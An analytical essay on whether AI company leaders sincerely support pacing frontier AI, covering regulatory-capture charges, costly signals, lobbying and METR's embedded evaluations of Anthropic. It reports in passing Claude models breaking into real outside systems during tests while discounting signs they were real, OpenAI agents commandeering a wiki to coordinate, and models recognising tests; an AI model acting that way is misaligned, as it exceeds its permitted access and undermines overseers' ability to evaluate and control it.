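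Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that an earlier call by Anthropic for a pause came days after the company confidentially filed to go public.

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI until March 2026, made the charge more sharply. He told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that their call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry benefits by shaping the rules meant to restrain it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks also accused the companies of wanting to suspend competition law "so you can form a cartel", and of seeking an approval process that would replace their ordinary liability for harm.

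The dare to slow down alone doesn't test a leader's sincerity, because a leader who honestly thinks her rival is more dangerous can refuse it and still welcome a joint slowdown. Competition law also gives the companies a legitimate reason to ask for government help. But Sacks was right that a company can do something by itself, and that its willingness to do so is informative.

His complaint about liability got a direct answer in November, when Amodei wrote that obeying a new AI law should not shield a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness. Amodei also wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal government's, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for protection from both lawsuits and state laws. Amodei had also publicly opposed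 a 2025 attempt to block state regulation, when a company that only wanted to avoid rules could have kept quiet.

Karpf's description of the plan as self-regulation is also harder to defend now. Amodei's November principles would let the government stop companies, including Anthropic, from training a model internally as well as from releasing it. He also wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution".

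A wish to avoid harsher regulation fits the evidence better than a wish to hold back rivals. When Amodei published his first essay, the midterm elections were less than two months away, legislators were demanding action and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that endorsing a slowdown may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. By the time of the second essay, Democrats were about to take control of Congress and had said they would regulate AI. A company that expects a law anyway has good reason to help write it. That doesn't make its proposals bad, but its support for regulation is weaker evidence of sacrifice in November 2026 than it would have been two years earlier.

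### Early warnings and independent experts

Alexander gives the most thorough reply to the cynics. He thinks it is clearly false that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to get rules that shut out competitors.

He first cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have more priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023, and Hinton left Google to do so. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If talk of doom were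 mainly a way to sell AI, LeCun, rather than Hinton, would have a reason to join in.

Alexander's other main argument is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. The evidence for Amodei includes a 62-page strategy discussion from October 2013. People who have left the companies, some at the risk of losing a fortune, are at least as worried as those who stayed.

Alexander's several kinds of evidence together make it very likely that most of the leaders who talk about the danger believe in it. A survey alone can overstate alarm, because people who worry about a question may be more willing to answer it. Karpf, who distrusts the plan, also thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, though he doesn't say the same of Altman or Musk.

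None of this supports the separate belief that these leaders should be the ones to build the technology. The survey had no question about whether the world would be safer with Anthropic or OpenAI in the lead. If anything, the people Alexander cites weaken the case for that belief. Hinton, Bengio and Daniel Kokotajlo share the leaders' fear, and it led them to campaign against the danger rather than compete to build a safer version. People with the same estimate of the risk but no company to protect have often reached a different conclusion about what to do. That may be partly because they are the kind of people who don't start companies, but fear alone clearly doesn't lead people to conclude that they should build the technology themselves.

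### A real fear and a convenient remedy

A leader can be truly afraid and still prefer, without noticing, the remedies that require her to give up the least. One sentence in Amodei's September essay fits this description. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

Someone could honestly design a slowdown that way because companies will more readily sign an agreement that preserves their current ranking, and a plan that asked Anthropic to give up its lead might never get started. But Amodei leaves out several remedies that would change the ranking, such as merging the leading projects or letting an outside body decide which company should continue. In his November essay, he gives three reasons for rejecting a halt altogether: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits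 are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely.

The argument depends most on the last of these claims, because if it were false the benefits would never arrive and winning the race would be no protection. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. He adds that Amodei has to hold this position, since only the belief that careful work can make the risks acceptable would justify Anthropic's strategy. Self-interest is probably most influential here. Nobody knows how hard it is to align superintelligence, so the evidence doesn't settle the question, and a leader who decided that the problem was too hard would have to close the company. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop in that case, but the people making that decision would be the ones with the most to lose from it.

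The November proposals are harder to explain as convenient remedies than the September ones. If Congress gave the government the power to block Anthropic's training runs, Anthropic's position would depend on the government's judgement. A leader who only wanted to protect that position would not suggest this unless he was confident that his company's runs would never be blocked.

### The argument over how to measure progress

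Companies that agree to limit AI progress need a way to measure it, and the choice of measure affects them differently. On November 23, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A week later, Altman and Brockman also recommended perplexity in their post calling for limits on superintelligence.

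To calculate perplexity, a tester takes a text the model has not seen and records the probability the model gave to each word that came next. Suppose the text has four words, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that, 1/4, is the typical probability, and perplexity is one divided by it, which is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

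Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is appealing because it is a single number that a company can calculate early, before anyone knows what a model will be able to do. On December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised three objections to it. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes. Such training can make a model much better at programming or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could still make its models more capable.

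Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. He also revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, because better algorithms had driven much of the progress. A cap on training compute at that level would therefore have allowed most of them.

| What the limit applies to | Which company it would bind most | How a company could get round it |
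|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | One that relies on better text prediction | More reinforcement learning |
| Computing power used in training | One that relies on larger training runs | Better algorithms |
| Using a new model to build the next one | One that has AI do most of its research | Relying on the previous model |

Whether a perplexity limit would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic more depends on how much each company gains from reinforcement learning and on their models' perplexities, which testers would have to measure on the same text. The limit Altman and Brockman proposed would bind Anthropic first if OpenAI gains more from reinforcement learning, and OpenAI first if it gains less. Kaplan's objections may also suit Anthropic, but their validity doesn't depend on his motives. Researchers can check whether reinforcement learning improves a model's abilities while its perplexity stays the same.

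How a limit works over time also matters because a fixed ceiling stops the leading company first. When Altman and Brockman proposed successive ceilings, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had just ranked OpenAI's newest model second to Anthropic's. But Amodei supports capability thresholds too, so this is not a clear case of each company wanting the limit that suits it. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, he wants the government to block models that cross these thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

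His proposed speed limit on self-improvement is clearer evidence against self-interest. Anthropic has told investors that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, so a strict limit would slow the work it most wants to speed up. But the company has adopted only a mild version, a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help build its successors. If it trained four such models a year, the waits would total 56 days, and it could use the previous model during each one.

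### What the companies have done since September

All the companies whose leaders endorsed pacing have gone on building. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. Musk had agreed that everyone should slow down, but two months later, on November 10, he predicted that his next model, Grok 5, would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK. None of this contradicts the plan the leaders endorsed, since Amodei's essay had said that pacing doesn't mean halting progress.

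Anthropic has done the most that outsiders can see. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Deutscher reports that Anthropic also plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety and is replacing outside software with its own code to make its model weights harder to steal.

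Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay could use up half of it. Anthropic would lose less ground if rivals slowed down too, and Altman and Brockman wrote on the same day that OpenAI had also delayed its next flagship model. Anthropic can still use its computers during the delay to improve and sell the models it already has. Some of the work also has commercial value, since a company whose model weights are stolen loses its most expensive asset.

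Anthropic went public in November, and Amodei announced the training delay less than two weeks later, too late to affect the price at which the company had sold its shares. Altman had said in an interview released on the day of the first essay that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. OpenAI's choice looks more cautious, but the company can still sell shares later and did not give up any ground to competitors by waiting.

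Google, SpaceX and Meta have made fewer commitments of their own. On December 3, Reuters reported that all three, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Since Zuckerberg's Meta and Huang's Nvidia are in the group, joining the agreement does not show that a company supports a slowdown.

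Each explanation of the leaders' motives leads one to expect something slightly different:

| If leaders are | They should | Since September |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking an advantage | Ask for rules that burden rivals and pay nothing alone | Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted delays, and Amodei proposed rules that could stop his own company |
| Afraid, and right that their company is safer | Accept delays shorter than their lead, press others to join and keep raising money | Anthropic did all of these |
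| Afraid, but biased towards their own company | Do the same, and find reasons to refuse anything that would cost them the lead | Nobody has yet asked them to give up the lead |

The delays are evidence against the idea that the calls for restraint were only a tactic, although six weeks is too short to rule out that a company was seeking goodwill through a delay that did it little harm. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's longer record as mixed, because the company sometimes does the right thing at its own near-term expense and sometimes doesn't. The delays can't show whether Amodei is right about Anthropic or merely attached to it, because either would lead him to give up a few weeks and protect the company's lead. A harder case may come soon if Anthropic's security work is unfinished in January and a rival has moved ahead, because the company would then have to decide whether to keep waiting.

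## How an outsider can assess the claims

Outsiders may learn something about Anthropic's leaders from whether the company keeps waiting in January. Most of the time, outsiders have to rely on what leaders say about themselves, and every leader has a reason to say it. How much that reason should count against them depends on what other evidence is available.

### What a motive proves

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a belief because of where it came from. A man selling his house has a motive to say that the roof is sound, but that doesn't make his claim false. He would probably say the same if the roof leaked, though, so a buyer who has only his word learns hardly anything about the roof.

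Bayes' rule shows how nearly. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company really is the best builder of powerful AI. Its leader would say so with a probability of 0.99 if it were true and 0.95 if it were false. After hearing her say it, the outsider should put the chance at

(0.30 × 0.99) / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.31

If the leader had nothing to gain, she might make the claim in only 30% of cases where it was false, and hearing it would raise the estimate to 59%. Her motive removes almost all of the claim's value as evidence, though it doesn't make the company any worse.

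Now suppose the company could make some expensive sacrifice for safety, and would do so with a probability of 0.60 if it were the best builder and 0.15 if it weren't. Seeing it make the sacrifice would move the outsider from 30% to 63%. The same figures also show what she should conclude if the opposite happens:

| What the outsider learns | Probability if the company is the best | Probability if it isn't | Her new estimate |
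|---|---|---|---|
| The leader says it is the best | 0.99 | 0.95 | 31% |
| The leader says it isn't | 0.01 | 0.05 | 8% |
| The company makes the sacrifice | 0.60 | 0.15 | 63% |
| The company declines to make it | 0.40 | 0.85 | 17% |

These probabilities are invented, and people will disagree about the right ones. But anyone who uses a piece of evidence should be able to say how likely that evidence would be if the company were no better than its rivals.

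A leader's motive matters less when listeners can check the argument, as they could with Jared Kaplan's argument about perplexity. But leaders also choose which facts to mention, so their interests are a good reason to look for what they left out.

Holden Karnofsky gave similar advice in his 80,000 Hours interview, telling listeners that they should not simply trust people who work at AI companies, himself included. He has since become more involved in Anthropic's official claims about its own safety, as one of the four writers of the main report in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). His advice also applies to that report's conclusion that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

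The companies' critics can also have a financial interest in what they claim. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, says that the heads of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta have all criticised Amodei, directly or by implication. Their complaints include that he is too gloomy and that he exaggerates the danger of models anyone can download. Such models compete with Anthropic's, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Some of Anthropic's investors complain that he won't take advice from experienced technology executives, and they stand to gain or lose money depending on whether he does.

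People who want to halt AI development also have interests, though usually smaller ones. Nate Soares, who posts online as So8res, runs an institute that campaigns for a halt and co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. He would lose much of his reputation if a company built superintelligence safely. The interests of Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, are harder to identify. He fought OpenAI over a California safety bill in 2025 and attacked Anthropic in 2026, so he is unlikely to be trying to help either company, though he could be too suspicious of both.

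### Sacrifices and admissions

A costly signal is evidence of sincerity because an insincere person would find it too expensive to send. In October 2026 Calvin published nine criticisms of Anthropic, and Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. The most striking was to delay the general release of its Mythos models. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic had the models in February but held them back until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

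To judge a sacrifice like this, an outsider has to subtract what the company gained from it. Suppose a delay loses a company $5 billion in sales but saves it $3 billion in expected lawsuit costs and brings in $1 billion from customers who trust it more, for a net cost of $1 billion. A company that cared nothing about safety might accept the same delay if it overestimated the lawsuit savings by more than $1 billion.

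Anthropic did gain something by waiting. During those months it gave the models to a few partners working on cyber defence, which helped its reputation and may have prevented attacks that people would have blamed on it. A company can also use an unreleased model for research, which is the use that matters most if AI is now building AI. But Anthropic lost sales and its rivals had time to catch up, so the delay probably still hurt the company a lot overall.

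Amodei's list also includes refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, strict filters on biology questions and a contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these things cost the company a lot, but thinks that in several cases other considerations compelled it to act. Amodei observed that anyone can find an ulterior motive for each decision. That is a fair complaint about some of his critics, because no sacrifice could change the mind of someone who would explain them all away as publicity. A critic can avoid this by naming in advance a sacrifice that would change her mind.

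However, the nine sacrifices aren't nine separate pieces of evidence. In the example above, a second sacrifice of the same kind would raise the estimate from 63% to 87% only if it were independent of the first. If all nine help build the same reputation, which attracts recruits and customers, one motive could explain them all.

Sacrifices are also better evidence that leaders are sincere than that they are right.

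A company's admission can be stronger evidence than a boast because a company that only wanted to look good would keep quiet. On July 30, 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. It also judged that the models' behavior was misaligned, since they discounted signs that the systems were real.

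By contrast, OpenAI seems to have known for months before the public did that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and were using it to work together, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026). But the comparison is less flattering to Anthropic than it looks, because the company found the missing transcripts while collecting material for the testers at METR and so may have expected the incident to come out anyway. Anthropic had also told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration explained such incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later backed away from the letter, as Mowshowitz recounts.

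Counting admissions can also make the company that searches hardest for its own failings look worse than its rivals. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that the company had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had once run unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz lists several more such failings in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A rival that never searched its records would have nothing to disclose. Some admissions also flatter the company making them, because calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful.

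### Fixed triggers and swapped names

A promise to stop is better evidence if the company sets the condition for stopping before it knows what it would lose by stopping, and if someone else decides when that condition has been met. The companies have mostly decided this for themselves, and they have revised several of their conditions. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could publish that opinion but could not make it binding, whereas an evaluator with the authority to decide might have obliged Anthropic to act.

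An outside judge can't make up for a badly chosen trigger for slowing down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a legal limit on risk, enforced by independent assessors. Its example is a rule that each company must cause less than a 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just below that limit for a year would impose a total risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114), which is close to the lower end of Amodei's own range for the chance that AI destroys humanity. The assessors would also have to measure a risk that nobody yet knows how to measure, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its preferred system needs more preparation and may be hard to run competently.

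An outsider with no inside access can apply the swap test by asking whether a company's leaders would accept the same conduct from a rival. Calvin used it against Anthropic in October. He listed nine things the company had done, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy use of Claude in its own research, and the end of its general pledge to pause. He argued that Anthropic's staff would have treated the same actions by OpenAI as proof of greed, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026).

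Amodei answered that the first four items, which also included a team to design computer chips, were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. He defended the changes to Anthropic's safety policies as necessary flexibility and took responsibility for the last three items, which he said the company could have handled better.

Some of these answers hold up better than others when the companies are swapped. Few people at Anthropic would think worse of OpenAI for designing its own chips. They might be less forgiving if OpenAI withdrew a promise to pause and called the change flexibility. Calvin also listed a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". If Elon Musk said this about xAI, it would justify xAI in racing Anthropic, and any other company could use the same argument. The remark also goes further than Amodei's November essay, in which he accepts that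 the race to the top can work for a company that isn't in the lead.

Amodei passed the swap test at least once, when he treated the attack by OpenAI's agents as a warning to his own company too.

The swap test goes wrong when the two companies differ in a relevant way. A surgeon with a good record may deserve more freedom than one with a bad record, and a careful company may deserve more trust with the same computing power. But anyone who says her own company is the more careful one has to give evidence for it. Calvin was also guessing how Anthropic's staff would react, so a better test would use something both companies have done. Anthropic and OpenAI have each said they may weaken some safeguards if a rival behaves recklessly, so an observer could compare what Anthropic's staff said about OpenAI's exception with what they said about their own.

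Critics should also test their judgments by swapping the company names. If OpenAI had kept a finished model from the public for four months, would Calvin have given it more credit than he gave Anthropic?

### Lobbying and resignations

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Soares says he isn't sure what is right for someone who thinks she can build superintelligence more safely than her rivals. But he argues that if she takes on the responsibility of building it, she has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that make this necessary. The companies have the most opportunity to do so through lobbying.

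In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should consider licensing the most powerful AI models. The following year California's legislature debated SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm and submit to outside audits. OpenAI opposed the bill, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both resigned from OpenAI, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

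California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a milder law that requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. That August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had already accepted similar federal or European ones. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Amodei says the company had argued for a stronger one.

A company can want regulation and still think a particular bill is bad, so opposing one bill proves little. OpenAI's preference for federal rules is also reasonable, because fifty different state laws could be hard to follow. But while Congress was unlikely to act, that preference placed no burden on the company. Opposition is more informative when a company supports regulation in general but resists it in several particular cases. It would help to know what the company asked for privately and whether it offered alternative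 wording that would have constrained it as much as the original bill.

Anthropic's own record on legislation also needs explaining. It asked California to weaken the enforcement provisions of SB 1047 before telling Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It also drafted a federal bill, which leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin objected that the draft required the government to meet an enormously high standard before it could block a dangerous model. The following month, Amodei said publicly that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

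Perhaps the criticism persuaded him. The draft may also have been an opening offer that Anthropic expected others to strengthen. Still, a company writes a private draft for the people who might enact it, so the draft can be better evidence of what the company hopes to get than a public essay. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to slow-moving trees that companies have to rouse before it is too late. If that comparison is right, the wording of the bills that companies give these institutions matters a great deal.

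Resignations provide evidence from people who knew what was happening inside the company. Their testimony is more valuable if they had something to lose by leaving, as when Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to promise silence. It is less valuable if they left for a rival or had a private quarrel with their boss. People who leave are also not a random sample of the staff, so an observer drawing conclusions about a whole company would want to know how many people left, how many stayed and whether those who stayed were free to talk.

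Reading what former employees wrote is also safer than accepting their former employer's account of it. In September 2026, the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans. According to So8res, Amodei replied that Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wasn't mainly expressing concern about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that description almost immediately.

### What evaluators have found at Anthropic

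Evaluators with access to a company can check things that outsiders cannot settle by reading. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the fullest example so far, and they gave outsiders reasons to doubt Anthropic's reasoning even where METR agreed with its conclusions.

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI automating research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models causing a catastrophe this way was very low. It relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR thought had too few respondents and poorly worded questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

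The next review, which METR published on October 20, covered the risk that Anthropic's models would pursue harmful aims of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of its August report. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it and did neither.

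The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

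They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, and this doubt matters more for the future than what they could confirm. If those methods would produce a finding of "low risk" whether the risk was low or high, the finding resembles the leader's claim that her company is the best. And if the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are weak, that reason will disappear as the models improve.

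Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement on October 15. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR employees now have company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis but can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants the evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

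The first large result appeared on November 5, after METR had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

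Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, since publishing the details could make the race worse, but it also means the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR at least had the right to disclose the redactions, and it provided a table describing what it could and couldn't discuss.

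Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this isn't enough. An accountant can audit a company's books because people agree on how to keep them. But there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify. She therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that many researchers can argue over it and develop proper standards. Her proposal conflicts with Anthropic's wish for secrecy, but some of the evidence, such as how well a company's monitoring works, would probably do little to help a rival build a stronger model.

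The six companies in the voluntary White House accord have until December 31 to hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the companies may choose auditors before anyone has agreed on what the auditors should look for. The value of these audits will depend on whether each auditor can see unreleased models and publish unfavorable findings without being replaced.

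### Whether the evaluators are independent

Karpf asks who will pay the embedded evaluators. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn, he expects them to apply for jobs there eventually. If they earn as much, the money will come from people with a large stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron.

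METR answers part of this objection by taking no money from Anthropic. It did accept tokens for free use of Anthropic's models, which Bot Mutiny says it spent mostly on analysing data. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that tokens are the main thing AI companies sell, so an evaluator that accepts millions of dollars' worth of them isn't independent. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Karnofsky's old organisation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. The most recent $10 million came through another organisation, and Gyges admits having no proof that Coefficient meant METR to receive it. A levy on every frontier company, paid into a fund that none of them controls, would deal with both problems. A rule that evaluators can't join a company for two years after assessing it would address the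 concern about future jobs.

The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges adds that METR's staff know this, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Throwing METR out would embarrass Anthropic, especially now that it has shareholders to reassure. This protects the evaluators a little, but least when they have found something that would hurt Anthropic more than throwing them out would. In November, Amodei said a new law should require embedded evaluators, among other things. If Congress passed such a law, it would largely meet the objection, provided that the company couldn't choose its own evaluator.

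METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw. AI safety is a small field, and its early members often knew one another before they joined competing organisations. People who understand frontier models well enough to assess them have usually met the people who build them. These ties can still bias an assessment, since advisers in experiments became partisan after a short time on one side. Evaluators from different professions, such as an Accenture consultant and a METR researcher, would help because they are less likely to have the same friends.

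METR's publications give some evidence of how much these ties affect it. It agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews, in May, October and November. Both an independent reviewer and a captured one would agree if the risk was low, so the agreement doesn't show which METR is. METR has also written that a client's report was inadequate, that its survey miscounted an answer and that its models might have crossed a threshold. A captured reviewer would be less likely to make these criticisms. They suggest that METR is willing to displease Anthropic, but they don't show what it would do if it concluded that Anthropic had to stop.

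Outside testers are also understaffed. METR has about 35 employees, by Gyges's count, while Anthropic has thousands. Testers elsewhere face worse conditions. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they often share a single connection to a model and reach its usage limit before they can finish. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes it hard to learn how they behave outside them. More access alone can't solve that. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well, EconoTimes reports.

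### Testing the claim "we are safer than our rivals"

The claim that one company is safer than its rivals can mean that it follows better safety practices, that its current models are less dangerous, or that it would be safer with superintelligence. Anthropic makes a useful example because there is more public evidence about it than about its rivals:

| Test | In Anthropic's favour | Reasons for doubt |
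|---|---|---|
| Costs paid | It held Mythos back for four months and delayed training its next model | It gained goodwill, and OpenAI has paused training too |
| Statements against interest | It disclosed incidents and its own training mistakes | It gave Congress a more comforting account |
| Outside triggers | It lets METR publish disagreements | Anthropic still decides when its thresholds apply |
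| Swap test | It treated OpenAI's worst incident as a warning to itself | Its staff might not accept its revised promises from OpenAI |
| Lobbying | It endorsed SB 53 | Its leaked draft would have overridden many state laws |
| Leavers | Coxon said he had not seen it compromise on safety | He still thought it was gambling with people's lives |
| Outside access | It has admitted METR, SecureBio and Accenture | METR doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk |

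This record makes it likely that Anthropic is more open about its failings than most of its rivals, and it somewhat supports the claim that the company follows better practices. But most of the evidence comes from studying Anthropic alone, so to conclude that it is safer, an outsider would need to know what the same tests would have found at other AI companies.

Comparative ratings should help outsiders assess a company's claim to be safer than its rivals. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index graded eight companies with help from a panel of independent experts. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including xAI and Meta, a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its preparations to keep control of much more powerful AI. The grades support Anthropic's claim to be safer than xAI or Meta, but give little support to its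 claim to be safer than OpenAI, the rival that Anthropic's leaders have distrusted most.

Those grades are a year old and predate OpenAI's escaped agents, Anthropic's revised pledge and METR's reviews. The index relied largely on what companies publish or tell the graders, so companies partly earn marks for openness. A company could score badly because its good safeguards are private, or score well on excellent documents that it ignores. The graders also had to weigh present harms against future catastrophe, and a different weighting could change the ranking. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and may therefore mark every company down, though that wouldn't obviously favour Anthropic over OpenAI.

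Tests of the models themselves should be more objective, but the companies don't all run or publish the same ones. The forum post *the perilous state of frontier ai* reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found companies consistently publish capability results but leave most of the safety benchmarks blank. A model may also score well because its developer trained it on similar questions. Even capability tests can fail. The same post reports that in June 2026 METR tried and failed to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software by itself.

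The best model for a fair comparison is a pilot study that METR ran early in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger that AI agents used inside a company might act against the company's wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part during the same month. If METR or another evaluator repeated the study with employee-like access to every company and the right to publish a ranking, it could settle much of the argument about present practices. It would also remove a disadvantage for Anthropic, since outsiders now know more about Anthropic's faults because it let people in to find them.

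No evaluator can yet test how a company would handle superintelligence, so Anthropic could be the safest of the four now and still be wrong that this justifies staying ahead.
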